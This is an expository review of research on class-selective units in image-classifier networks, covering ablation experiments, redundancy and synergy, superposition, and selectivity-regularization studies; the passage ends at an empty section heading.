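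Bau and colleagues avoided the problem by ranking units on training pictures and measuring the damage on other pictures. They used a VGG-16 network trained on Places, which is slightly shallower than VGG-19. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt performance on a given class. The four units most important for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

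Bau and colleagues scored each class by how well the network told it apart from all the others, on a balanced scale where guessing gives 50%. For ski resorts, the network started at 81.4%. Removing the top four units lowered this to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to guessing. When they kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, the score was still 77.7%. Across all 365 classes, removing a class's top 20 units lowered its score to 53.0% on average.

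Removing the 20 ski-resort units lowered accuracy over all classes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%, but more than half of that loss came from other classes. Even a fall from 100% to 0% on ski resorts would have lowered the average by only 0.27 percentage points, and it fell by 0.7. One would expect losses in other classes if the network also uses its snow and tree units for other scenes. Bau and colleagues found that the units important to the most classes were also the ones that best matched a recognisable concept.

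A ranking based on single ablations can miss redundant units. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, dealt with this by borrowing a formula from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are filters and the winnings are the network's performance V:

value of filter i = average over all orderings of [V(filters before i, together with i) − V(filters before i)]

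If either of two filters is enough to recognise goldfinches, whichever comes first in an ordering gets the credit for that ordering. Each comes first in half of the orderings, so each receives half the total value.

Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, has 17,216 filters, which can be ordered in far too many ways to calculate this exactly. Ghorbani and Zou instead sampled random orderings and stopped working through each one once so few filters remained that the network had practically failed. They concentrated their sampling on filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. To ablate a filter, they held its output at its mean.

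Ghorbani and Zou first used overall accuracy as the performance measure V. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%, whereas removing 20 random filters had no effect. So some small sets of filters are vital to almost every class, and many of these filters are in the early layers. Dropout reduced this dependence but didn't eliminate it. In a smaller network that they trained with dropout to classify faces by gender, removing the top 30 filters still ruined performance.

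To find filters that matter to one class, they set V to the share of that class's pictures the network recognised, and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For each of the four classes they report (carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells), removing the top 40 filters sharply lowered accuracy on that class and left overall accuracy intact. For carousels, removing 10 filters lowered accuracy to 20%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. The test set had only about 25 pictures per class, so 8% is about two pictures.

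As in the other experiments of this kind, Ghorbani and Zou chose filters by their measured effect and looked afterwards at what activated them. One of the important dumbbell filters responded to dumbbell shapes and another to people with visible arms, presumably because people often hold dumbbells in photographs. The unchanged overall accuracy is weaker evidence of a clean removal than it appears, because Ghorbani and Zou had already excluded the filters that mattered most to overall accuracy. With 1,000 classes, ten related classes could also each lose 10 points while the average fell by only 0.1.

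### Choosing units by selectivity first

A test of whether selective units matter should choose units by their selectivity, then measure the damage from ablating them. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) did this with groups of units in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They trained AlexNet on unlabelled ImageNet pictures to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. They then used a separate set of pictures to identify units that responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. These domains are much broader than ImageNet's classes, none of which is called "face".

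Prince and colleagues trained a linear probe to name the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its average top-5 accuracy was 61.5%. When they set all the network's face-selective units to zero, accuracy on the ten worst-hit classes fell by an average of 53.2 points. They used separate pictures to identify these classes and to measure the damage, so the losses do not have the upward bias of Zhou and colleagues' largest drops. The worst-hit classes included several dog breeds and objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. When the researchers zeroed the scene-selective units instead, accuracy on the same ten classes rose by 2.4 points.

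Across the 1,000 classes, those that had activated the removed units more strongly tended to lose more accuracy. The correlation between activation and the change in accuracy averaged −0.57 over the four domains. When Prince and colleagues instead removed equally large groups of random units, the correlation was nearly zero. This supports using selectivity to predict which classes will lose accuracy, at least for large groups. It is weaker evidence about single units, and a group that responds to faces doesn't correspond to any one class.

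In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) studied damage to whole tasks. They trained a single network based on VGG-16 to identify people by their faces and to classify objects, then ranked the filters in the last convolutional layer by how much removing them damaged each task. The filters that mattered most for faces were largely separate from those that mattered most for objects, although nothing in the network's design required this. Because each task had hundreds of classes or more, the experiment doesn't show whether one could remove the network's ability to recognize a single person or a single kind of object without harming the rest of that task.

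## Why can a selective unit be removed with so little effect?

Removing the 20 units that matter most to a class can reduce a network's accuracy on that class to near chance, but removing one selective unit rarely does, even for the class it responds to most strongly. Other units may carry the same information, later layers may give the unit little weight, or the unit may be too weakly active to make a difference. The network may also never have represented the class in a single unit. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same network.

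### Spare copies

Suppose two units in a network both detect goldfinches. On a picture of a goldfinch, each adds 3 to the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus that of its closest rival. The other units together add −2. The losses below are for a network with two classes.

| Copies left | Margin | Answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 | right | 0.02 |
| One | 3 − 2 = 1 | right | 0.31 |
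| None | −2 | wrong | 2.13 |

Each removal lowers the margin by 3, but only the second changes the answer, so accuracy reveals nothing when either copy is removed alone. Measuring the loss helps only partly, because it rises by about 0.3 after the first removal and by about 1.8 after the second. The surviving copy does no extra work here, since the network simply had margin to spare. (In some language models other components do change their output to make up for a loss, an effect called self-repair.)

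If selective units have spare copies, removing many of them together should do far more damage than single ablations suggest. Liu, Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed units cumulatively from fully connected networks that classify digits, items of clothing or the CIFAR-10 pictures. They ranked the units by mutual information and by a measure they call Kullback-Leibler selectivity, which depends only on whether a unit is active or silent:

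selectivity = largest value, over all classes y, of Σ P(t | y) × log₂[P(t | y) ÷ P(t)]

Here t is either "active" or "silent", and P(t | y) and P(t) are how often the unit is in that state for pictures of class y and for all pictures, respectively. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is active for every goldfinch and nothing else scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A unit that is silent for goldfinches and equally active for everything else gets the same score, although its class selectivity index is only about 0.06.

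When Liu and colleagues ranked all the units of a network together, neither measure predicted well which removals would hurt performance. Most of the units with low mutual information were in the first hidden layer, where they detect general features that later units need, so removing the lowest-ranked units first could severely damage the network. When they instead ranked and removed units one layer at a time, removing a layer's highest-scoring units generally did the most damage in networks with rectifiers. Liu and colleagues call this a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups, here layers, can disappear or reverse when the groups are combined.

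Leavitt and Morcos say this study found a benefit from selectivity in cumulative ablations but not in single ones. But all its ablations are cumulative, and the contrast is between ranking units across the whole network and ranking them within each layer. Ranking across the whole network can't explain every contrary result, because Kanda and colleagues found their negative correlation within a single layer of AlexNet. They deleted units one at a time, however, so both findings could be true if highly selective units have more near-copies than other units. Neither study measured this, so it remains a conjecture.

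Liu and colleagues found strong signs of redundancy in the fourth hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network. They had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring units before the network lost its ability to classify, yet 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy. In the third layer, only about 70 units were active. Removing them disabled the network, while removing all the others made almost no difference. The third-layer result is little evidence for selectivity in particular, since any measure that scores inactive units at zero would have predicted it.

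Other results also suggest that selectivity is not a simple measure of importance. In the second layer of the clothing network, removing the least selective units first did more damage than removing units at random, which fits Kanda and colleagues' finding that networks do best with a mix. The relationship between selectivity and importance was weak in networks with sigmoid units, an older alternative to the rectifier, and in networks trained with batch normalization.

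### Information that only a group carries

Synergy is the opposite of redundancy and means that units are informative only in combination. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two on-off units are each unrelated to the class of a picture, but the picture belongs to one class when exactly one unit is on and to the other class otherwise. Both units have a class selectivity index of 0, yet removing either one would leave the network guessing. A network with both redundancy and synergy can therefore lose some selective units with little effect while still depending on some unselective ones.

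Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, measured the balance between redundancy and synergy with a quantity called O-information. For n variables Z₁ to Zₙ it is

Ω = (n − 2) × H(all) + Σ [H(Zⱼ) − H(all except Zⱼ)]

where H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits, and the sum runs over all n variables. A positive Ω means that redundancy dominates, and a negative one that synergy does. Three identical on-off variables, each on half the time, have a joint entropy of 1 bit, as does each variable alone and each pair, so Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1. In the example with two units and a class, the joint entropy is 2 bits, each variable has 1 bit and each pair has 2, so Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1.

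Clauw and colleagues trained 20 small networks on digits, each with three hidden layers of 20 units, and searched every layer for the most redundant and most synergistic sets of units. Redundancy dominated the first layer, and synergy dominated the last. They note that this seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who thought ablation did less damage in deeper layers because of redundancy there.

The conflict may be smaller than it appears. A layer of 20 units can hold fewer copies than the layers Liu and colleagues studied, some of which had more than 250. Clauw and colleagues also measured each unit's weighted sum before the rectifier, whereas ablation removes the activation after it. They estimated entropy by converting the values to a normal distribution and treating them as jointly normal. If jointly normal variables are independent in pairs, they are also independent as a group, so this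 estimate can detect some kinds of synergy but not the kind in the two-unit example.

Clauw and colleagues wanted to find out whether the synergistic sets matter without testing a damaged network, so they reset the weights and retrained only the synergistic units, with the others frozen. Accuracy fell less than when they chose the units to retrain at random or by each unit's own mutual information. The synergistic sets can evidently learn the task, but the test doesn't show how much the original trained network relied on them.

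### A repeated unit is not always removable

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) distinguish two properties that are often both called "redundancy". They call a unit redundant if its activation is a linear combination of the activations of other units in its layer, and prunable if removing it hardly changes the network's answers. They trained several kinds of image classifier at widths from a quarter to four times the standard. They measured prunability by ablating random units until a fifth of the network's answers had changed.

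In all but two comparisons, doubling a network's width more than doubled the number of prunable or redundant units. A wider network therefore tends to have a larger share of units it could do without, although the number of other units grows too. Prunable and redundant units did not always increase together. In AlexNets trained on CIFAR-10, changing the spread of the random starting weights produced more of one kind and fewer of the other.

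Casper and colleagues use constructed networks to show why a repeated unit may not be prunable. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 and feeds a class score with a weight of 6. Two copies of the unit, with any outgoing weights that add up to 6, can replace it without changing what the network computes.

| Outgoing weights of the two copies | Contribution with both | Without the first | Without the second |
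|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 53 and −47 | 6 | −47 | 53 |

All six units have the same activation, so they are equally selective, but the effect of removing one ranges from nothing to an enormous error. Training may seldom produce anything as extreme as the last row, but that row shows that repetition alone doesn't make a unit safe to remove. Casper and colleagues found that dispensable units are common, but they did not measure class selectivity, so their experiments don't establish that selective units are especially likely to be dispensable.

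### The weights that the index leaves out

For a unit in the last layer before the class scores, one can calculate exactly what ablation does. The score of class c is a constant plus a weighted sum of the activations in that layer:

score of c = b(c) + Σ w(c, j) × a(j)

where a(j) is the activation of unit j and w(c, j) is the weight from that unit to class c. Setting unit k to zero removes one term from each score and leaves the rest alone. The gap between the scores of classes c and d therefore changes by

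−a(k) × [w(c, k) − w(d, k)]

A goldfinch unit might have a weight of 0.5 to goldfinch, 0.2 to canary and −0.1 to school bus. If a goldfinch picture gives it an activation of 8, ablating it reduces the goldfinch's lead over the canary by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 and its lead over the school bus by 8 × 0.6 = 4.8. The network's answer changes only if one of these reductions is larger than the lead it reduces. If the weights to goldfinch and canary were both 0.5, ablating the unit would not change the goldfinch's lead over the canary, however strongly the unit responded.

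The formula also accounts for some of the classes that improve after an ablation. If the same unit has an activation of 2 on a canary picture, removing it raises the canary's lead over the goldfinch by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which may be enough to correct a wrong answer. Ablation has no effect on pictures where the unit's activation is already zero, and for a highly selective unit in a network with 1,000 classes, those can be nearly the whole test set.

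Morcos and colleagues defined the class selectivity index from class-mean activations alone, so it does not depend on a unit's outgoing weights. Two units with identical activations have the same index even if one has large outgoing weights and the other has none. There is therefore no mathematical reason to expect that removing a unit with a high index will have a large effect, and any such relationship has to come from training.

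Units in earlier layers affect the scores through further layers and rectifiers, so the formula no longer holds exactly. A common approximation multiplies a unit's activation by its gradient, the rate at which a score changes as the activation changes. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) used a more stable version, which averages the gradient over several steps, to calculate how much each feature map of a ResNet-50 contributed to the network's top score. Contributions were concentrated in fewer maps than activations were. Some highly active maps lowered the score of the network's answer, an effect that can't be seen from their activations alone.

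Melander and colleagues then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, to find groups of maps that contribute together. For each ImageNet class, they took the group most closely associated with it and removed the maps with the most weight in that group. This destroyed recognition of the class with fewer removals than when they built the groups from activations. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the maps greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on other classes. They used ImageNet's validation pictures both to form the groups and to test them, which may exaggerate the effects. But the activation-based groups had the same advantage, so the comparison is still informative.

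### Selective and active

In the score-gap formula, the size of a unit's activation matters as much as its weights. Hayne and colleagues examined activation size and selectivity together in four networks trained on ImageNet, testing 50 classes in AlexNet and eight each in VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. They measured selectivity as a unit's mean activation for the chosen class minus its mean activation for other classes, which differs from the class selectivity index. They measured magnitude as the unit's mean activation over all pictures.

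For each class and layer, the researchers divided the units into four equal bands by selectivity, and each band into four equal cells by magnitude. They ablated the cells of this 4-by-4 grid one at a time and recorded the rank deficit, the number of places the correct class falls in the network's ranking. If goldfinch drops from first place to fifth on a goldfinch picture, the deficit is 4.

In all four networks, removing the cell whose units were both the most selective and the most active caused the largest average deficit, usually far larger than removing neighbouring cells did. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, removing that cell made bookcases fall by nearly 300 places out of 1,000, whereas juncos, a kind of small bird, never fell by more than 60 whichever layer lost its cell. Ranking units by selectivity alone would mix this cell with three others that matter much less, which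 Hayne and colleagues suggest is why earlier studies found only weak effects. The pattern was less clear in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where several other cells also mattered.

Hayne and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the units in each cell. The probes recognised a class best from the units most selective for it and from the units most selective against it, which respond more to other classes. Yet removing the units selective against a class did not stop the network from recognising it. The score-gap formula may explain this. If a unit is almost inactive for goldfinches and active for most other things, a probe can treat its inactivity as evidence of a goldfinch. But the rank deficits for goldfinches come only from pictures of goldfinches, where the unit is already close to zero, so setting it to zero changes almost nothing.

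These results have two limits as an explanation of single units. Each cell holds a sixteenth of its layer (256 neurons in AlexNet's fc6), so the experiment shows the effect of removing large groups together. The scale of a unit's activation is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying a rectified unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output exactly the same. But it makes the unit's magnitude and its selectivity, as Hayne and colleagues define it, ten times as large, so the unit may move to the top corner of the grid even though removing it has the same effect as before. (The class selectivity index doesn't change, because it is a ratio.) High activity can therefore indicate importance only to the extent that training keeps outgoing weights at comparable sizes.

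### More features than units

These explanations all assume that a class has its own unit or units. A network may instead represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Two units are enough for three features if, for example, goldfinches activate only the first unit, school buses only the second, and beaches both. This works as long as goldfinches and school buses rarely appear in the same picture. Neither unit belongs to a single feature, so removing the first would both erase the goldfinch feature and make beaches indistinguishable from school buses.

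In larger layers, each feature can be a direction in activation space that involves many units. Suppose a goldfinch gives each of 100 units an activation of 1. The matching direction, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.1 for each unit, and the strength of the feature is 100 × 1 × 0.1 = 10. Zeroing one unit lowers the strength to 9.9, a loss of 1%. Zeroing all 100 would remove the feature, along with everything else those units help to represent. The alternative is to remove the direction v from the vector of activations a:

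new a = a − (a · v) v

This removes the goldfinch feature from all 100 units at once and leaves any feature at right angles to v intact. But a layer of n units can have at most n directions that are all at right angles to one another. If the layer has more features than units, some of their directions must overlap, and removing one feature will disturb others at least slightly.

Researchers usually look for such directions by training a sparse autoencoder, which converts a dense list of activations into a list of features that are mostly zero (*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied the method to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The pictures that most activated CLIP's own units had no single theme, while some of the learned features corresponded to blond hair,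 to land or water backgrounds, or to written words. *SALVE* (2025) found features that were active mainly for one class, such as churches or English springer spaniels, in both a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Superposition would explain why a unit responds to unrelated objects, but the unit could also be responding to a shape or texture they share.

Learned features don't guarantee a clean removal either. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that blurring the parts of aircraft pictures where selected features were active weakened the classifier's evidence more than blurring random parts. But it concludes that single features are not necessarily decisive and that some may still mix several concepts. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablated fifteen features in the language model GPT-2 that each responded to a particular name, and the model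 still gave the right name on 98% of prompts. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar result for single units in a language model of unusual design, interprets it as redundancy, and argues for ablating directions instead.

### Tests on newer architectures

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Vision transformers serve largely the same purpose, but they divide a picture into patches and repeatedly exchange information among them, with fully connected layers in between. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied a vision transformer that fills in the hidden parts of radar images. In this model, 36 neurons responded selectively to speckle, the grainy noise in radar images. Singh and Krishna ran the model on noisy scenes but set chosen neurons to the values they had on clean versions of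 the same scenes.

Resetting the 36 speckle-selective neurons made the reconstruction slightly worse, recovering −2.5% of the quality lost to noise. Resetting 64 other neurons in the first fully connected layer recovered 44.1%. Singh and Krishna had chosen these 64 by multiplying the change in each neuron's activation by its gradient, which takes account of the neuron's effect on the output. Depth could explain part of the difference, because 33 of the 36 selective neurons were in deeper layers. But when Singh and Krishna compared equal numbers of neurons within the deeper layers, choosing by effect recovered 18.8% and choosing by selectivity recovered −3.1%.

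The 64 neurons also mattered on clean images, where holding them at their mean values lowered the correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene by 0.042. Doing the same to comparable sets of neurons lowered it by at most 0.002. The experiment tests the general gap between a neuron's selectivity and its effect more than it tests the removal of a class, because speckle is noise, not a class, and restoring a neuron differs from removing it.

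Two other studies suggest that groups of components are a better target than single units. In a vision transformer version of CLIP, *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) identified circuits of neurons that together represent a concept. Ablating these circuits lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, while ablating the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.81. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) ablated sets of class-specific neurons in a model that classifies sounds, which affected those classes more than ablating random sets did. The country and pop music classes improved, as some classes did in the image classifiers.

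The results in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) call for caution in interpreting small effects. The study ablated whole blocks of layers, rather than units, in an image model that combines transformer layers with another design called Mamba. It compared each ablation with a disturbance of equal size that carried no information about the block. These disturbances reproduced the ranking of single blocks by importance, so the ranking mostly reflected where the network was sensitive to disturbance. Ablating a group of blocks of the same type had several times the effect of ablating each block alone and adding the results, and disturbances of matching size reproduced much less of that extra damage.

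## Does a network need selective units in order to learn?

To find out whether a network needs selective units in order to learn, researchers have to change selectivity during training and compare the resulting networks. Ablation tests a network after training, so it cannot show whether the network had to learn the units it relies on, or whether a selective unit that contributes nothing to the finished network helped earlier, while other units were still learning.

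### Selectivity as part of the loss

Leavitt and Morcos did this with a regularizer, which is an extra term in the loss that steers training towards networks with some chosen property:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

Cross-entropy is the ordinary loss, and the experimenter chooses α before training. A negative α penalizes selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and an α of zero gives ordinary training. The method works because the class selectivity index changes smoothly with the weights, so training can calculate which way to move each weight to raise or lower the index.

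Leavitt and Morcos calculated mean selectivity by averaging the index over the units in each layer, then averaging the layer means. Suppose a layer of 64 units has a mean index of 0.1 and a layer of 512 units has a mean of 0.5. Averaging by layer gives 0.3, while pooling all 576 units would give about 0.46, because most of them are in the wide layer. Later layers are usually wider, so they would have dominated the regularizer if the units had been pooled. Leavitt and Morcos exempted the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective for the network to classify anything.

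An α of −1 adds a small penalty compared with the ordinary loss of a network that guesses evenly among 200 classes. Such a network has a cross-entropy of ln 200, or about 5.3. If its mean selectivity is 0.35, the penalty is 0.35.

### Lowering and raising selectivity

The main experiments used ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, and Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small pictures in 200 classes. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each value of α. They also trained ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Some of the lower selectivity values below come from dividing the ordinary value by the reduction factor they report.

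| Network | Ordinary mean selectivity | Mean selectivity after suppression | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | no change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | fell by about 2% |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | fell by about 1% |

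ResNet18 was most accurate at α = −1, but every value tested from −0.1 to −2.5 gave higher accuracy than ordinary training. Accuracy fell increasingly far as α went below −3.5, where mean selectivity was 0.10. In the published version of the study, Leavitt and Morcos added ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, which gained about one percentage point of accuracy when selectivity was suppressed.

These results are better evidence that class selectivity is unnecessary for learning than that it is harmful. All three designs could lose most of their selectivity with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy improved only on Tiny ImageNet. That dataset has few training pictures per class, and many kinds of regularizer can improve accuracy when data are scarce. A comparison with an equally strong penalty on some other property would help show whether lower selectivity caused the improvement.

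Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, even at α = 0.1, the smallest strength tested. ResNet18 was about six points less accurate at α = 2 than at α = −2, and by α = 5 its accuracy had fallen to about 25%. ResNet20's accuracy fell faster, dropping 5% by α = 0.7.

Comparing equal positive and negative values of α is not quite fair, because mean selectivity in ResNet18 can fall by at most 0.35 but can rise by up to 0.65. At α = 5, the network can therefore lower its loss by up to 3.25 by becoming more selective, which is more than half the cross-entropy of random guessing, so it is not very surprising that classification suffers. The small loss of accuracy at α = 0.1 is more informative, because greater selectivity can then lower the loss by at most 0.065.

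Leavitt and Morcos considered several other reasons why raising selectivity might do harm:

- A strong reward left many ResNet20 units dead, meaning that they output zero for every picture. A modified rectifier that lets some negative values through eliminated the dead units, but accuracy still collapsed.
- A unit can earn a high index by staying silent for nearly every picture. At α = 0.7, however, most units were active for at least 80% of pictures, and accuracy had already dropped.
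- The reward might tie each unit to whichever class it happened to prefer early on. Yet almost every unit changed its preferred class at least once, and introducing the reward gradually gave similar results.

The effect of suppressing selectivity also depended on depth. When Leavitt and Morcos suppressed it only in the first three layers, ResNet18 improved and ResNet20 was almost unaffected. When they suppressed it only in the last three, ResNet20 lost accuracy, and ResNet18 gained less than half a point, and only under weak suppression. Early layers therefore seem to need class selectivity least.

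Units with little preference for any class can still support a classifier. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the information may lie in how the units' activations vary together. For example, four on-off units can give each of 16 classes its own pattern, with each unit active for eight classes. Each unit then has a selectivity index of only about 0.36, but the four together identify the class exactly.

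### Had the selectivity moved elsewhere?

The regularizer penalizes selectivity only in individual units, so a network might reduce its penalty by moving selectivity into combinations of units. Suppose a network has two classes. Unit A outputs 3 for goldfinches and 2 for school buses, while unit B outputs 2 for goldfinches and 3 for school buses. Each unit has a selectivity index of 0.2. But the combination 3A − 2B equals 5 for goldfinches and 0 for school buses, so its index is 1. The next layer computes weighted sums of this kind, so it could recover the selectivity that the individual units appear to lack.

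Leavitt and Morcos first tested for this with canonical correlation analysis, which looks for linear combinations of units in one network that match linear combinations in another. If one layer's activations are a rotated or stretched copy of the other's, the distance between them is zero. Networks trained from different random starting weights are never that close, so Leavitt and Morcos used the distances between networks with the same negative α as a baseline. Low-selectivity networks were further from ordinary networks than this baseline at every suppression strength in ResNet20, and at all but the weakest in ResNet18. The gap grew with stronger suppression.

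The penalty had therefore done more than rotate the activations, but that doesn't prove the selectivity was gone, because two networks can also differ in ways unrelated to selectivity. The baseline also doesn't measure how much ordinary networks differ from each other.

In a second, more direct test, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest mean selectivity. They chose the directions using one set of pictures and measured their selectivity on another. The directions were always more selective than individual units, as expected from a search for the highest selectivity. But their selectivity also fell as suppression became stronger, so the network had not moved all of its selectivity into combinations of units.

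This test also guards against a simpler way to evade the penalty. A network could add a constant to a unit's activations, which would lower the unit's index without losing any information, because the next layer can subtract the constant. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted each direction's minimum value before they calculated its index, which should undo most such shifts. But like the regularizer, the test averages over a whole layer, so ten highly selective directions among hundreds of unselective ones would hardly change the mean.

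The last two convolutional layers of both ResNet18 and ResNet20 were an exception. Their most selective directions stayed about equally selective however strongly the regularizer suppressed selectivity in single units, so the selectivity had largely moved into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that closeness to the output may counteract the regularizer. This makes sense because each class score is a weighted sum of the activations just before it. A network that classifies well must therefore have, for each class, a direction in those activations along which the class stands out, even if no single unit separates it.

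### Selectivity during the first epochs

Ordinary training produces selective units, even though networks can apparently do without most of their selectivity. To find out why, Ranadive and colleagues tracked ResNet-50 networks as they trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). A ResNet-50's layers form four groups, numbered 4 to 7 from early to late.

Mean selectivity rose steeply in all four groups during the first epoch, and the rise was already visible after 2,000 batches of 128 images, about a fifth of the epoch. Selectivity then fell over the next few epochs and levelled off in groups 4, 5 and 6, but stayed high in group 7. Ranadive and colleagues therefore describe the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network as a vestige of early training.

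To see whether the network used these units while selectivity was high, they ablated units cumulatively at different epochs. Within one group, they removed units either at random or in order of selectivity, starting with the most selective. Accuracy changes greatly during training, so they rescaled each ablation curve to make the epochs comparable. In groups 4 and 6, removing the most selective units first did relatively more damage in the early epochs than in later ones, although the pattern was less clear in group 5. Random removal did about the same relative damage throughout training.

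Even in the early epochs, removing random units did more damage than removing the most selective ones in groups 4, 5 and 6, as it did in the finished networks. In group 7, removing the most selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training, which fits the group's position next to the output.

Ranadive and colleagues used the regularizer to test whether the early rise in selectivity helped the network learn. They applied it only to groups 4, 5 and 6, with α = −20, far stronger than the values that had started to hurt performance in the earlier study.

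| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start, then left on | Clearly worse, with no full recovery in 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Close to ordinary training |
| During the first four epochs only | Worse at first, then recovery by about epoch 20 |

Strong suppression therefore made a large difference only during the first epoch. Even when suppression began at the start, networks with α = −1 performed about as well as ordinary ones, whereas α = −5 did some harm and α = −10 did much more. This is broadly consistent with the results of Leavitt and Morcos, who also suppressed selectivity from the start and saw little harm when the suppression was moderate. However, the values of α are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different datasets and regularized different layers.

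Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units must emerge early for training to succeed. But the networks with the temporary penalty were strongly suppressed throughout the first epoch, which they consider critical, and still caught up once the penalty ended. To contrast early and late training, they cite Achille and colleagues (2018), who found that corrupted data early in training permanently impaired a network. Early suppression of selectivity did no such permanent damage. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a network learns poorly if strong suppression begins before it has learned anything and never stops.

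Another possible explanation is that the penalty is large enough to disrupt early learning, even if selectivity itself has no special role. Guessing evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a cross-entropy of about 6.9. With α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.3 adds a penalty of 6, so an untrained network can reduce its loss almost as much by becoming unselective as by learning to classify. By epoch 5, the network already has useful features and may only need to adjust them. Applying an equally strong penalty to something else during the same epoch would help separate the two explanations.

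Some other results fit either explanation. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also lowered accuracy, at every strength from α = 1 to α = 20. Both suppressing and rewarding selectivity made the networks choose a few classes too often in the early epochs. Ranadive and colleagues take the harm from both as a sign that ordinary training reaches roughly the right amount of selectivity, but both would also be likely to do harm if early training is easily disrupted.

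In the smaller ResNet18 and ResNet34, suppressing selectivity again did more harm when it began at the start of training than when it began at epoch 5. However, the early rise in selectivity appeared only in groups 6 and 7 of these networks, so the penalty cannot have caused this harm by disrupting an early peak across all the layers it covered.

### Were the early layers a shortcut?

Ranadive and colleagues propose that selective units appear early because the network starts out almost linear. In a fully linear network, every layer only computes weighted sums, so many layers can do no more than one, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. Nonlinear steps such as the rectifier make depth useful by letting later layers build complex features out of simple ones.

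If the network is nearly linear at first, its early layers can help separate the classes directly. For example, a filter that responds to yellow might provide crude evidence for a goldfinch, and the residual network's shortcut connections could carry that evidence to the later layers with little change. On this hypothesis, all the layers become class-selective together, and the later ones use the early ones' selectivity. As training continues, the network becomes less linear, and the early layers can specialise in features that serve many classes.

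The supporting evidence comes from centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similarly two layers represent the relations among a set of pictures. The early and late layers were very similar in the first epochs, then became much less similar at around the same time as selectivity fell in the early and middle layers. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. Shortcut connections can keep layers similar even in a network that isn't linear, and similarity alone doesn't show that the late layers rely on class information from the early ones.

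Ranadive and colleagues present this account as speculation and leave open how early selectivity contributes to training. An experiment could test it by blocking class information from passing from early to late layers during the first epoch, without penalizing selectivity. If the account is right, this should slow learning much as the penalty did.

### Robustness to altered pictures

The results so far concern accuracy on ordinary test pictures, which falls only slightly when selectivity is reduced. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos used the same regularizer to test whether selectivity affects how well networks classify altered pictures. They distinguished natural corruptions, such as blur and noise, from adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker calculates from the network's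 weights to make it give a wrong answer.

Lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural corruptions but more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and higher selectivity had the opposite effect. Two networks can therefore be similarly accurate on ordinary pictures but differ in robustness. Selectivity may not be necessary for accuracy, but it does affect what a network learns.

Leavitt and Morcos tried to explain the vulnerability by measuring dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary. Networks with lower selectivity had higher dimensionality in their early layers, and adversarial images increased that dimensionality more than corrupted ones did. In networks with low selectivity, changes to the input also had more consistent effects across units and images. They argue that this consistency gives an attacker more units to exploit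 at once. The measurements fit the explanation but do not show that dimensionality caused the vulnerability, because changing selectivity also changes other properties of the network.

### What "not necessary" covers

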